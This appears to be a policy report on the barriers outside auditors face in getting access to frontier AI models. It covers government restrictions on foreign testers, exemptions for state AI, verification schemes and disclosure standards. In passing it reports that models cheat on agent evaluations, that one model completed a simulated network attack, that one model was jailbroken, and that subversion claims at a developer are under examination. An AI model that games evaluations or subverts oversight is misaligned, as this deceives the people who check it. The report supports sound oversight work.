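In autumn 2024, invited researchers attacked AI systems in an exercise connected with NIST, the US standards agency, and wrote a report on the flaws they found. One of them says in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report was never published. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the change of government may not be the whole explanation. The participant's account makes it fairly certain that the report stayed unpublished, but the claim about the motive comes from unnamed sources.

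CAISI, which belongs to the same agency, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). That count doesn't show how many evaluations found a serious problem, or whether the developer fixed it. CAISI does publish some of its work, including an account of how models cheat on agent evaluations. Britain's AISI has given detailed results for individual American models, reporting, for example, that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts.

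Some secrecy is reasonable. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to state their aims and methods clearly but to withhold jailbreak details and test sets on weapons or hacking, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A government could follow this advice and still publish the name of each model it tested, the date, the kind of access and whether the developer made changes. It could protect an unannounced product by withholding the name until release.

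### American limits on foreign testers

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

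The table lists the events in order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) covers June and July, and Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) covers September.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect on foreign testers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models | They lose access, as do American users |
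| 26 June | Anthropic may give Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies, all American | None regain access |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day; Mythos 5 stays limited |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | AISI does not receive it |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US tests are complete | AISI has to wait |
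| 12 October | A British minister announces that AISI is testing the latest models | AISI has access again, at least to some |

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a government official said the June order was issued because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the evidence behind the order.

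The June order affected foreigners inside the United States as well as customers abroad, because US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access within the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that this can include contractors, and staff who reach the model indirectly through an internal tool. For example, an audit firm in San Francisco with two Canadians on a team of five would have had to keep both of them away from the model and from any software that sent it requests. Going to court would have been too slow. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a legal start-up whose developers in Canada lost access, filed a challenge on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the restrictions.

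#### Britain's lost and recovered access

The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer kept from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI confirmed in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the United States had the model when it was released. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

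The White House's later request is also well supported, since a US official described it to Politico and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The US official said reviewing models first was "our policy with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only three weeks earlier, so either the American review had been quick or the policy had exceptions.

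The US can review a model first and still leave time for other testers. If a developer has a model ready 20 business days before launch, a five-day US review leaves AISI 15 days, but a 19-day review leaves it only one, which is too short for most of the tests described earlier. A fixed deadline for the US review would therefore protect AISI's testing time while still letting the US go first.

The official's reason is strongest when a model has found a dangerous flaw in American systems, because the owners need time to fix it before more people learn of it. This justifies a delay but doesn't explain why a trusted ally should never test the model. The policy also gives priority to the smaller team, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham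 warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal by the US. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed" about relying on someone else's technology.

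#### The European Union and other countries

The EU also had to negotiate with Washington. Quartz reports that Anthropic considered American clearance a condition for giving foreign governments access to Mythos. Accounts differ on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received the model before the June ban began. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* says it had, while The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes talks still in progress. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September but did not get Mythos 5.1.

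These cases involved voluntary access. The EU's new power to demand a model could lead to a sharper conflict, because the EU might order a developer to provide a model that the US government forbids it to export. The developer would then have to break one law or the other, unless the EU or the US gave way. Keeping the model off the European market might avoid the problem, but European users would lose the product.

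South Korea has no such power over American exports either. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that Kim Myuhng-joo, head of the country's AI safety institute, said the restrictions had unsettled national institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share information before it took similar action. The University of Surrey describes a more ambitious proposal, in which governments would guarantee each other access instead of leaving it to commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would discourage a sudden refusal, though a later president could still withdraw from it.

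### Clearances, visas and state laws

An auditor who uses classified material, such as intelligence on foreign weapons programmes, needs a security clearance. The United States grants these almost exclusively to its own citizens. It is not publicly known how often it has required clearance for tests of commercial models. In August 2026, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asked the administration which agencies decide on foreigners' access and on what legal basis. It also raised the role of independent experts. An auditor should ask the same questions before hiring a team.

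A government can also refuse auditors a visa, though there seems to be no well-documented case of a government doing so to stop an AI audit. In December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. The bans did not concern AI audits, but one of the five, Imran Ahmed, runs an organisation that had also tested how ChatGPT answers teenagers' questions about self-harm and drugs.

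The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

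The order has not yet kept any auditor out under Illinois's audit law, because developers do not have to hire auditors until 2028. It could still weaken the law, because a developer that expects a court to strike down the requirement has less reason to negotiate access now, and an auditor has less reason to hire staff for the work.

### AI that the state develops or uses

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because the exemption covers only these purposes, the Act would apply to police using an army's image-recognition system to investigate burglaries. If an army buys a chatbot that is also sold to the public, the developer keeps its duties for the public product, but the army's purely military use falls outside the Act.

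Other rules have similar gaps. South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. The White House's 2025 rules for federal agencies' use of AI do not cover national security systems.

These exemptions matter because a test of the public model can't establish how the military version behaves. The military may give it different instructions, connect it to weapons or intelligence databases, and remove refusals that protect the public. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, use Mythos in cyber operations. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview could show what the model can do, but not who approves the agency's targets or whether anyone can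 stop an operation that goes wrong.

The developer may not be able to insist on outside audits either. Chatham House reports that a directive of 5 June 2026 ordered US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that made outside audits of military use a condition of sale might therefore lose the contract.

#### Who can still look

National audit offices have legal powers that private auditors lack. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a right to the agencies' records and can sue to get them. But it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and those activities are likely to involve some of the most sensitive AI.

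Inspectors general work inside US departments and can investigate them independently. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining certain sensitive matters, but the inspector general must report this to Congress within 30 days. This rule is useful because at least some people outside the department learn of the refusal. But the system depends on inspectors being able to displease the government without losing their jobs, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

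In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by public bodies, including a police system for predicting where crime would occur. Only three met all of its basic requirements, and the police had not checked their system for bias. The auditors had enough access to the agencies to establish this. But they also found that the office responsible for identity data could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, because an outside supplier had developed it. A right to enter a government office is of limited use if the supplier has the code and the contract gives the office no right to examine it. The audit covered civilian and police systems, so it is weak evidence of what the Court would see in an intelligence agency.

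Parliamentary committees can summon and question officials, but they often lack the staff to test a system, and even a meeting can take a while to arrange. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI that it had left his House of Commons committee's request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members were away. The committee wanted evidence on AI and work, not an audit of AISI, and the delay may just reflect a busy summer. Still, AISI depends on developers to answer its requests promptly, so Parliament could reasonably expect the same from AISI.

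### Reasons for secrecy and possible compromises

Governments have better reasons for secrecy than most companies. A published test of a military system may show an enemy how to defeat it. If an auditor reports that a drone fails to recognise vehicles under snow, the enemy knows when to move its vehicles. A test can also expose intelligence sources, because questions about a foreign country's secret weapons programme reveal what the government knows and perhaps who supplied the information.

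Auditors with security clearance can solve part of the problem of secrecy. They can write a full classified report for ministers and a parliamentary committee, and a shorter one for the public. The public version could state that the system failed a basic reliability test and that the ministry has until June to fix it, without revealing the conditions in which it failed. But the government grants the clearance and can usually withdraw it, so these auditors have much the same reason to avoid offending the government as other auditors have to avoid offending a developer they depend on for future access. It would help if the auditor reported directly to parliament and the government had to justify any withdrawal of clearance to a judge.

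Managed access is another compromise, and it already exists in the Chemical Weapons Convention. When inspectors visit a sensitive site, the host may cover equipment, remove confidential papers and log off computers. It can also let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening every room. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No country has ever requested one of the convention's short-notice "challenge inspections", so the managed access rules for those inspections remain untested in a real dispute.

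At an AI laboratory, the host could hide the model's architecture and let inspectors run approved tests inside a secure enclave. Inspectors don't need to see the architecture to check whether a model can help build a weapon, but they need to see much more to check for a hidden training run, because the host could put the evidence in whatever it covered.

### How states could verify an agreement

No international agreement on AI yet provides for such inspections. On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency. One of its principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI plans to publish details of proposed standards before the group's next meeting. Trump has dismissed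 the need for international guardrails, so the United States looks unlikely to agree to inspections for now.

Researchers have worked out how inspections could function. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules:

1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can check later.
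2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the recorded runs.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Sampling makes the third step manageable. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 for a banned run. Inspectors who examine 300 declared chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one used in that run. However, the sample can't include chips the country never declared, so the result is reliable only if the tracking in the fourth step is.

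Remote measurement can help find undeclared sites. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment, and electricity records can show that it uses as much power as a small city. Neither reveals what the chips are computing, so a site that serves chatbots to millions of people can look much like one that trains a forbidden model.

To tell them apart, inspectors need equipment closer to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining security features built into chips with separate monitoring devices and information from staff, such as whistleblowers. Using several independent methods makes cheating harder because a state would have to defeat all of them. But much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attacks. Rival governments would also want to examine the monitoring hardware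 themselves. AVERI could accept some reliance on Google's services in the double-blind pilot, but China would be very unlikely to accept relying on an American company in this way.

### The example of Iran

Over several years, Iran has gradually withdrawn access from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran accepted unusually close inspections under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran later began to cut back its commitments.

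| Date | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Visit enrichment sites daily, use cameras and electronic monitors, and request access to undeclared places |
| February 2021 | Continue ordinary inspections, but no longer demand the additional access; the cameras kept recording, and Iran kept the recordings |
| June 2022 | Continue ordinary inspections without the deal's cameras, which Iran had ordered the agency to remove |
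| September 2023 | Continue with a weaker team, after Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors |
| July 2025 | Nothing on site; after Israeli and American air strikes, Iran suspended cooperation by law and the inspectors left |
| September to November 2025 | Visit some undamaged sites, but not the bombed enrichment plants; Iran declared a new agreement on inspections void in November |

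The losses at the intermediate stages are easy to underestimate because some access continues. Inspectors were still visiting Iran in 2022, but without the cameras, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran was making. It warned that it could not fully reconstruct the missing period, even if Iran later let the cameras back in. An AI auditor would face the same problem if a company stopped keeping training logs for six months and then resumed.

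Inspection agreements normally let a state object to individual inspectors. In 2023, Iran used that right to remove the inspectors who knew its enrichment programme best. States could use the same tactic under an AI treaty that gave them an unlimited veto over inspectors. A treaty could instead limit the number of objections each year or require the state to accept a replacement with equal expertise.

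Iran also questioned the inspectors' neutrality, claiming that an IAEA resolution passed the day before Israel's first strikes in June 2025 had helped to justify the attack. Whether or not that is true, a government will be reluctant to admit inspectors if it expects their findings to help attackers bomb its sites or, in the case of AI, hack them. Agreements therefore need strict rules on who receives a site's location and technical details.

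The comparison with AI has limits. Iran had a treaty obligation to accept inspections, so the IAEA could declare a breach, whereas no country has accepted a similar duty for AI. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, compare the result with the records and sometimes find traces on a wall years later. A copy of a model's weights can fit on a few hard drives, and deleting it may leave nothing to find. Chips and power supplies are easier to count, but a data centre, unlike an enrichment plant, has many ordinary uses, so an inspector who counted every chip would still have to find out what the chips had been used for.

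## Measuring the barriers

An auditor can count the days of access it had at a company, but it has no way to count records it doesn't know exist. Outsiders know even less, because they rarely learn who asked for access and didn't get it. Two published instruments provide some information about access. Auditors use AEF-1, a reporting standard, to disclose the conditions they worked under, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares developers. Neither shows how often developers refuse an auditor's requests.

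### What auditors disclose under AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in external evaluations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Auditors therefore wrote the standard they report against. They are well placed to know where access fails, but they had less reason to be strict about their own finances.

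AEF-1 states its conditions as claims that are either true or false of a finished evaluation, such as that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A checklist adds narrower questions, such as whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Yes-or-no answers make it easy to compare two audits, but they can't show the extent to which a condition was met.

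| Subject | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Answered the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report and for its assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 | Takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot and will report on it against AEF-1 |
| Access | Lists the kinds of internal evidence it received | Will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined |
| Transparency | Says whether redactions removed evidence that mattered to its conclusions | Will say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

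Transluce's column consists mostly of promises, because its pilot was only due to start in early December. METR has disclosed more. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, lists the documents METR received, including a draft of Anthropic's own internal review. It also reports that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion. To calculate the share of requests that Anthropic fulfilled, a reader would also need to know how many questions METR asked and how many documents it requested.

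The review shows that a cooperative developer can still get a critical report. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

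The most detailed criticism of the Forum is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He argues that its members are too close to the AI industry, through people who move between them and money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The head of Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. After people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, he examined its conflict-of-interest rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

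#### Recent employment and job offers

The checklist's question about employment covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He notes that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it. Another METR employee, credited in the Frontier Risk Report, had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies in that report. The report's checklist does not mention this.

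The best reply to Bak-Coleman is that AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, even if no specific question covers them. METR seems to have done this for the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to METR's own disclosures. But a general duty lets the evaluator, who has the conflict, decide what is relevant. The *PNAS* rule Bak-Coleman cites calls for disclosure and wouldn't exclude anyone, so defenders couldn't answer him by arguing that AI auditing has too few experts to exclude everyone who has worked for a developer. The Forum could fix most of this by adding two questions, one about the past four years and one about pending offers.

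#### Competitors' stakes

The condition on control applies only to the developer under audit. A rival developer could control the auditor without violating this condition, although AEF-1 would require the auditor to disclose any shares the rival held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

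In the Forum's defence, a tie to a rival is unlikely to make an auditor too kind to the company it is auditing. It could instead lead to an unfairly harsh report or a leak, and either would give developers a good reason to refuse access next time. Disclosure alone seems too weak to prevent this. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the related recommendations. Similarly, an auditor with a tie to a rival could help run tests but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

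#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. This is true, but no disclosure standard could, because the developer decides who sees its next model. Preventing this requires a contract or a law. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for protection from retaliation in its open letter.

METR's experience is some evidence against the strongest form of the worry that developers drop auditors who criticise them. Anthropic went ahead with a much deeper assessment in August, three months after METR publicly called the company's evidence inadequate. OpenAI also kept working with METR after the Hugging Face report. But dropping an auditor as well known as METR would have attracted attention. A better test would compare how often developers invite auditors back after critical reports and after favourable ones, which would require dozens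 of audits, including some by small firms.

Bak-Coleman finds further gaps in AEF-1 concerning relatives, friends and colleagues, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He complains that AEF-1 neglects the older literature on conflicts of interest. That neglect explains many of these gaps, since medical journals have already dealt with most of them.

### Putting numbers on conflicts of interest

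Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several ways in which assessors can become dependent on a developer. They may rely on regular contracts from one company, own its shares, receive bonuses tied to its financial performance, or take a job there later. An auditor could publish four figures that cover most of this:

- the share of its yearly income that comes from the audited developer, including the value of free model use
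- the value of the developer's shares that its staff hold
- the number of months since each team member last worked for the developer
- the number of team members who join the developer within two years of the audit

An auditor can collect these figures without anyone's permission, so refusing to publish them would be hard to excuse. But the income figure can understate how much an auditor depends on a developer. METR estimates that its free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1 per cent of the commitments it raised in the six months to August. That percentage doesn't account for METR's need for access to OpenAI's next model.

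California may provide a place to publish such figures. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. If the registry included those contracts, anyone could work out which auditors get most of their work from one developer.

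### The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index starts from the external evaluation requirement in the EU's Code of Practice. The institute then collects what each developer has published and surveys the companies. In the late 2025 edition, the entries on external testing cover up to five subjects: who tested what, the level of access, the security of the auditor's prompts, the right to publish, and whether the tests ended before broad internal use.

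Much of the survey evidence comes in fixed bands. For example, a company may report that its longest testing window was more than two weeks but no more than three. Access levels range from the ordinary interface with filters on, through the same interface with filters off, to a helpful-only or base model.

The survey records the longest window and the highest level of access that any tester received. A developer that gave one auditor five weeks and eight others two days would report five weeks. OpenAI's window of two to three weeks may apply to only one of its nine testers. The survey would be more useful if it also asked for the median window.

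The entries also contain facts that a score would not show. OpenAI makes the final decision on which parts of an auditor's report appear in its system cards, and Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time.

A panel of outside experts reads the evidence and gives each company a letter grade in several broad domains. The external testing entry counts towards the risk assessment grade instead of getting its own, so a developer with strong internal tests could earn a respectable grade while giving auditors very little access. The underlying entries are therefore more useful than the grades for comparing access.

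The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers launched in 2023, gave a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it met. Three concerned outside access: whether the company disclosed a procedure for granting it, whether outsiders had black-box access, and whether they had full access. Two people applying these rules should reach much the same score, which is harder to guarantee with expert grades. But a company can earn the black-box point by selling an ordinary subscription, and one that publishes its weights can earn the full-access point without ever admitting an auditor. The indicators measure how open a model is to everyone, which is weak evidence of how its developer treats auditors.

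### One indicator for each barrier

For each barrier that a developer can create, the table lists a corresponding measure for governments. "New" means the measure does not come from a published index or standard. All the measures for governments are new.

| Barrier | Measure for a developer | Origin | Measure for a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Business days allowed | Future of Life Institute, which records the longest window in weeks | Legal power in force to require a minimum period |
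| Late delivery | Median business days from request to delivery | New | Penalties imposed for late or incomplete answers |
| Refused requests | Share of requests granted in full | New, though Transluce has promised the data for its pilot | Times the government has used a power to compel access |
| Missing records | Share of relevant records seen | New; METR used the method in the Hugging Face investigation | Number of government AI systems exempt from outside audit |
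| Controlled interviews | Share of relevant staff whom the auditor may interview without permission | New | Legal power in force to question staff |
| Redaction | Number of redactions that affect a conclusion | New as a count; METR already publishes a statement on this | Share of the government's own tests that it publishes |
| Retaliation | Adverse acts against auditors or their sources | New | Penalties imposed for retaliation |

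Several of these need a rule for doubtful cases. A redaction affects a conclusion if the auditor has to weaken or drop it, or if readers can no longer see the main evidence for it. Removing an engineer's name would not normally count. Adverse acts include lawsuits, withdrawn access, and the dismissal or punishment of staff for talking to auditors. Disputed acts need a separate count. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say the company objected to their contact with outsiders, so a fair entry would be two alleged acts and none established.

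The measures for governments belong together because a legal power can look impressive even if it is never used. The European Commission's power to evaluate models, for example, would score highly as a legal power but zero for use. For the United States, the number of tests is easier to find than the share published, because CAISI has not listed all its evaluations. Exempt systems are even harder to count, since a defence ministry is unlikely to publish a list. An outsider could instead record which body, such as a national audit office, has the right to examine each ministry's systems.

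### An invented request log

Suppose an auditor makes *n* requests and the developer grants *g* of them in full before the audit ends. The grant rate is

G = g / n

The delay *t* is the number of business days between a request and its full delivery, or infinity if the developer never delivers everything. The median delay is the middle value when all *n* delays are sorted, so with nine requests it is the fifth. Refusals count as infinite delays because leaving them out would reward a developer for refusing difficult requests instead of fulfilling them late.

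The following log is invented. The audit lasts 30 business days.

| Request | Day asked | Outcome | Day delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 1 | Granted | 2 | 1 |
| Raw chain of thought | 1 | Granted | 4 | 3 |
| Version without safeguards | 1 | Granted | 6 | 5 |
| Reward records from training | 2 | Partly granted: the developer chose the sample | 20 | Infinite |
| Monitoring logs | 3 | Granted | 17 | 14 |
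| Staff messages about an incident | 5 | Refused | | Infinite |
| Interviews with three engineers | 6 | Partly granted: one engineer | 16 | Infinite |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | Refused | | Infinite |
| Server records of computing use | 10 | Granted | 28 | 18 |

The developer granted five of nine requests in full, so G = 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If partial grants counted as successes, the rate would be 78 per cent. Anyone who publishes the rate therefore needs to state how they counted partial grants.

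The median delay is 18 days. Counting only the five granted requests lowers it to 5 days, which makes the developer look much faster than it was. The auditor received the server records with two days left to read them, so access that counts as granted may still have come too late to help.

A second auditor might ask the same developer only for the checkpoint, the chain of thought and the version without safeguards. Its grant rate would be 100 per cent and its median delay 3 days, but it would learn less than the first. Auditors doing the same kind of work could make their results comparable by agreeing on a standard list of requests and publishing what share of it they received. If the nine items above were the list, the first auditor's share would be 56 per cent and the second's 33 per cent. Rates based on few requests also need caution, because with nine requests one decision changes the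 rate by 11 percentage points.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, was unusually deep. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company had shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress, and interviews with its researchers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the work took about 11 weeks. The exact dates and redaction terms below come from uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, so anyone relying on them should check the original.

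An empty cell means that neither METR's summary nor the press coverage appears to give a figure.

| Measure | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Business days allowed | 57 weekdays, from 12 August to 29 October |
| Median delay | |
| Share of requests granted | |
| Share of relevant records seen | |
| Share of staff open to interview without permission | |
| Redactions that affect a conclusion | Some; no total |
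| Adverse acts | None reported |

The 57 days are well above the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues suggest for testing a model. But the 57 days cover the whole assessment, and METR may not have had every kind of data from the start.

Four cells remain empty, including the grant rate and the share of records seen. NDTV quotes METR describing "unprecedented access to internal data", which may well be right but doesn't show what METR asked for and didn't get. METR could fill at least two of the cells from its own correspondence. The share of records seen is harder to measure, because METR would need a second set of records for comparison, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

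Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report. It could remove anything non-public, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on removed evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see much of the evidence for one of the report's most worrying conclusions.

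METR handled this about as well as the terms allowed. It published a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss, from which someone could calculate the share that readers can see. It also acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a better reason than most, since a description of what speeds up AI research could help every rival. Anthropic could still let a second auditor read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

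McCandlish also said the assessment was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators. The terms differed too, since METR's October agreement limits redactions to categories fixed in advance. A single redaction score for Anthropic would hide this difference, so scoring each audit separately makes more sense.

Adding the measures into one total would not help either. METR had far more time at Anthropic than in the Hugging Face investigation, but redactions seem to have removed more of the evidence behind its conclusions there. The two audits might get the same combined score, which would hide what was wrong with each.

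### How the figures can mislead

The published figures come only from auditors whom developers admitted, because those who are turned away write no report. Suppose ten auditors approach a company, each planning the same number of requests. The company turns four away and grants 90 per cent of the requests from each of the other six. The six reports show an average grant rate of 90 per cent, but the true figure for all ten auditors is 54 per cent. A registry like California's could reduce the problem by letting auditors record a refused approach, with publication delayed if they fear losing a later chance of access. Some would still keep quiet. A few might file hopeless requests just to make a developer look bad, so the registry would have to record what each auditor asked for and whether the auditor was qualified.

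Most of the data are also self-reported, since companies answer the Future of Life Institute's survey and auditors write their own AEF-1 disclosures. The developer and auditor could each keep their own request log and publish both. They would probably agree on the dates but disagree on what counts as granting a request in full, and those disagreements would be informative.

A developer could make its record look better by asking the auditor to split one easy request into ten, granting them all, and refusing the one that matters. In the invented log, the outright refusals were for staff messages and fine-tuning, which a reader might care about more than the other seven requests together. Weighting the requests by importance would only lead people to argue about the weights instead. Publishing the log, with sensitive names removed, is simpler and lets readers judge for themselves.

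Measuring the rights auditors have does not show whether auditors use those rights. A developer that lets auditors interview any employee without its permission could score 100 per cent on that measure even if no interviews took place, because auditors lacked the time or employees declined. Similarly, if a regulator has never fined a developer for refusing access, developers may be complying, or the regulator may be asking for little. Counting the regulator's demands, and how many of them developers met in full, helps to distinguish these explanations.

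Good access doesn't guarantee useful results, a concern that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises about the developers' recent promises. An auditor can receive every file and still test the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessments could protect AI companies more than people, and a high access score on an irrelevant audit would have that effect. It would help to record whether an auditor's access was enough to confirm or refute each claim it set out to check. Apollo Research, for example, is to examine four such claims about subversion at OpenAI. If its reports settle two of them and explain which missing records left the other two open, readers will learn more than they would from the number of files Apollo received.
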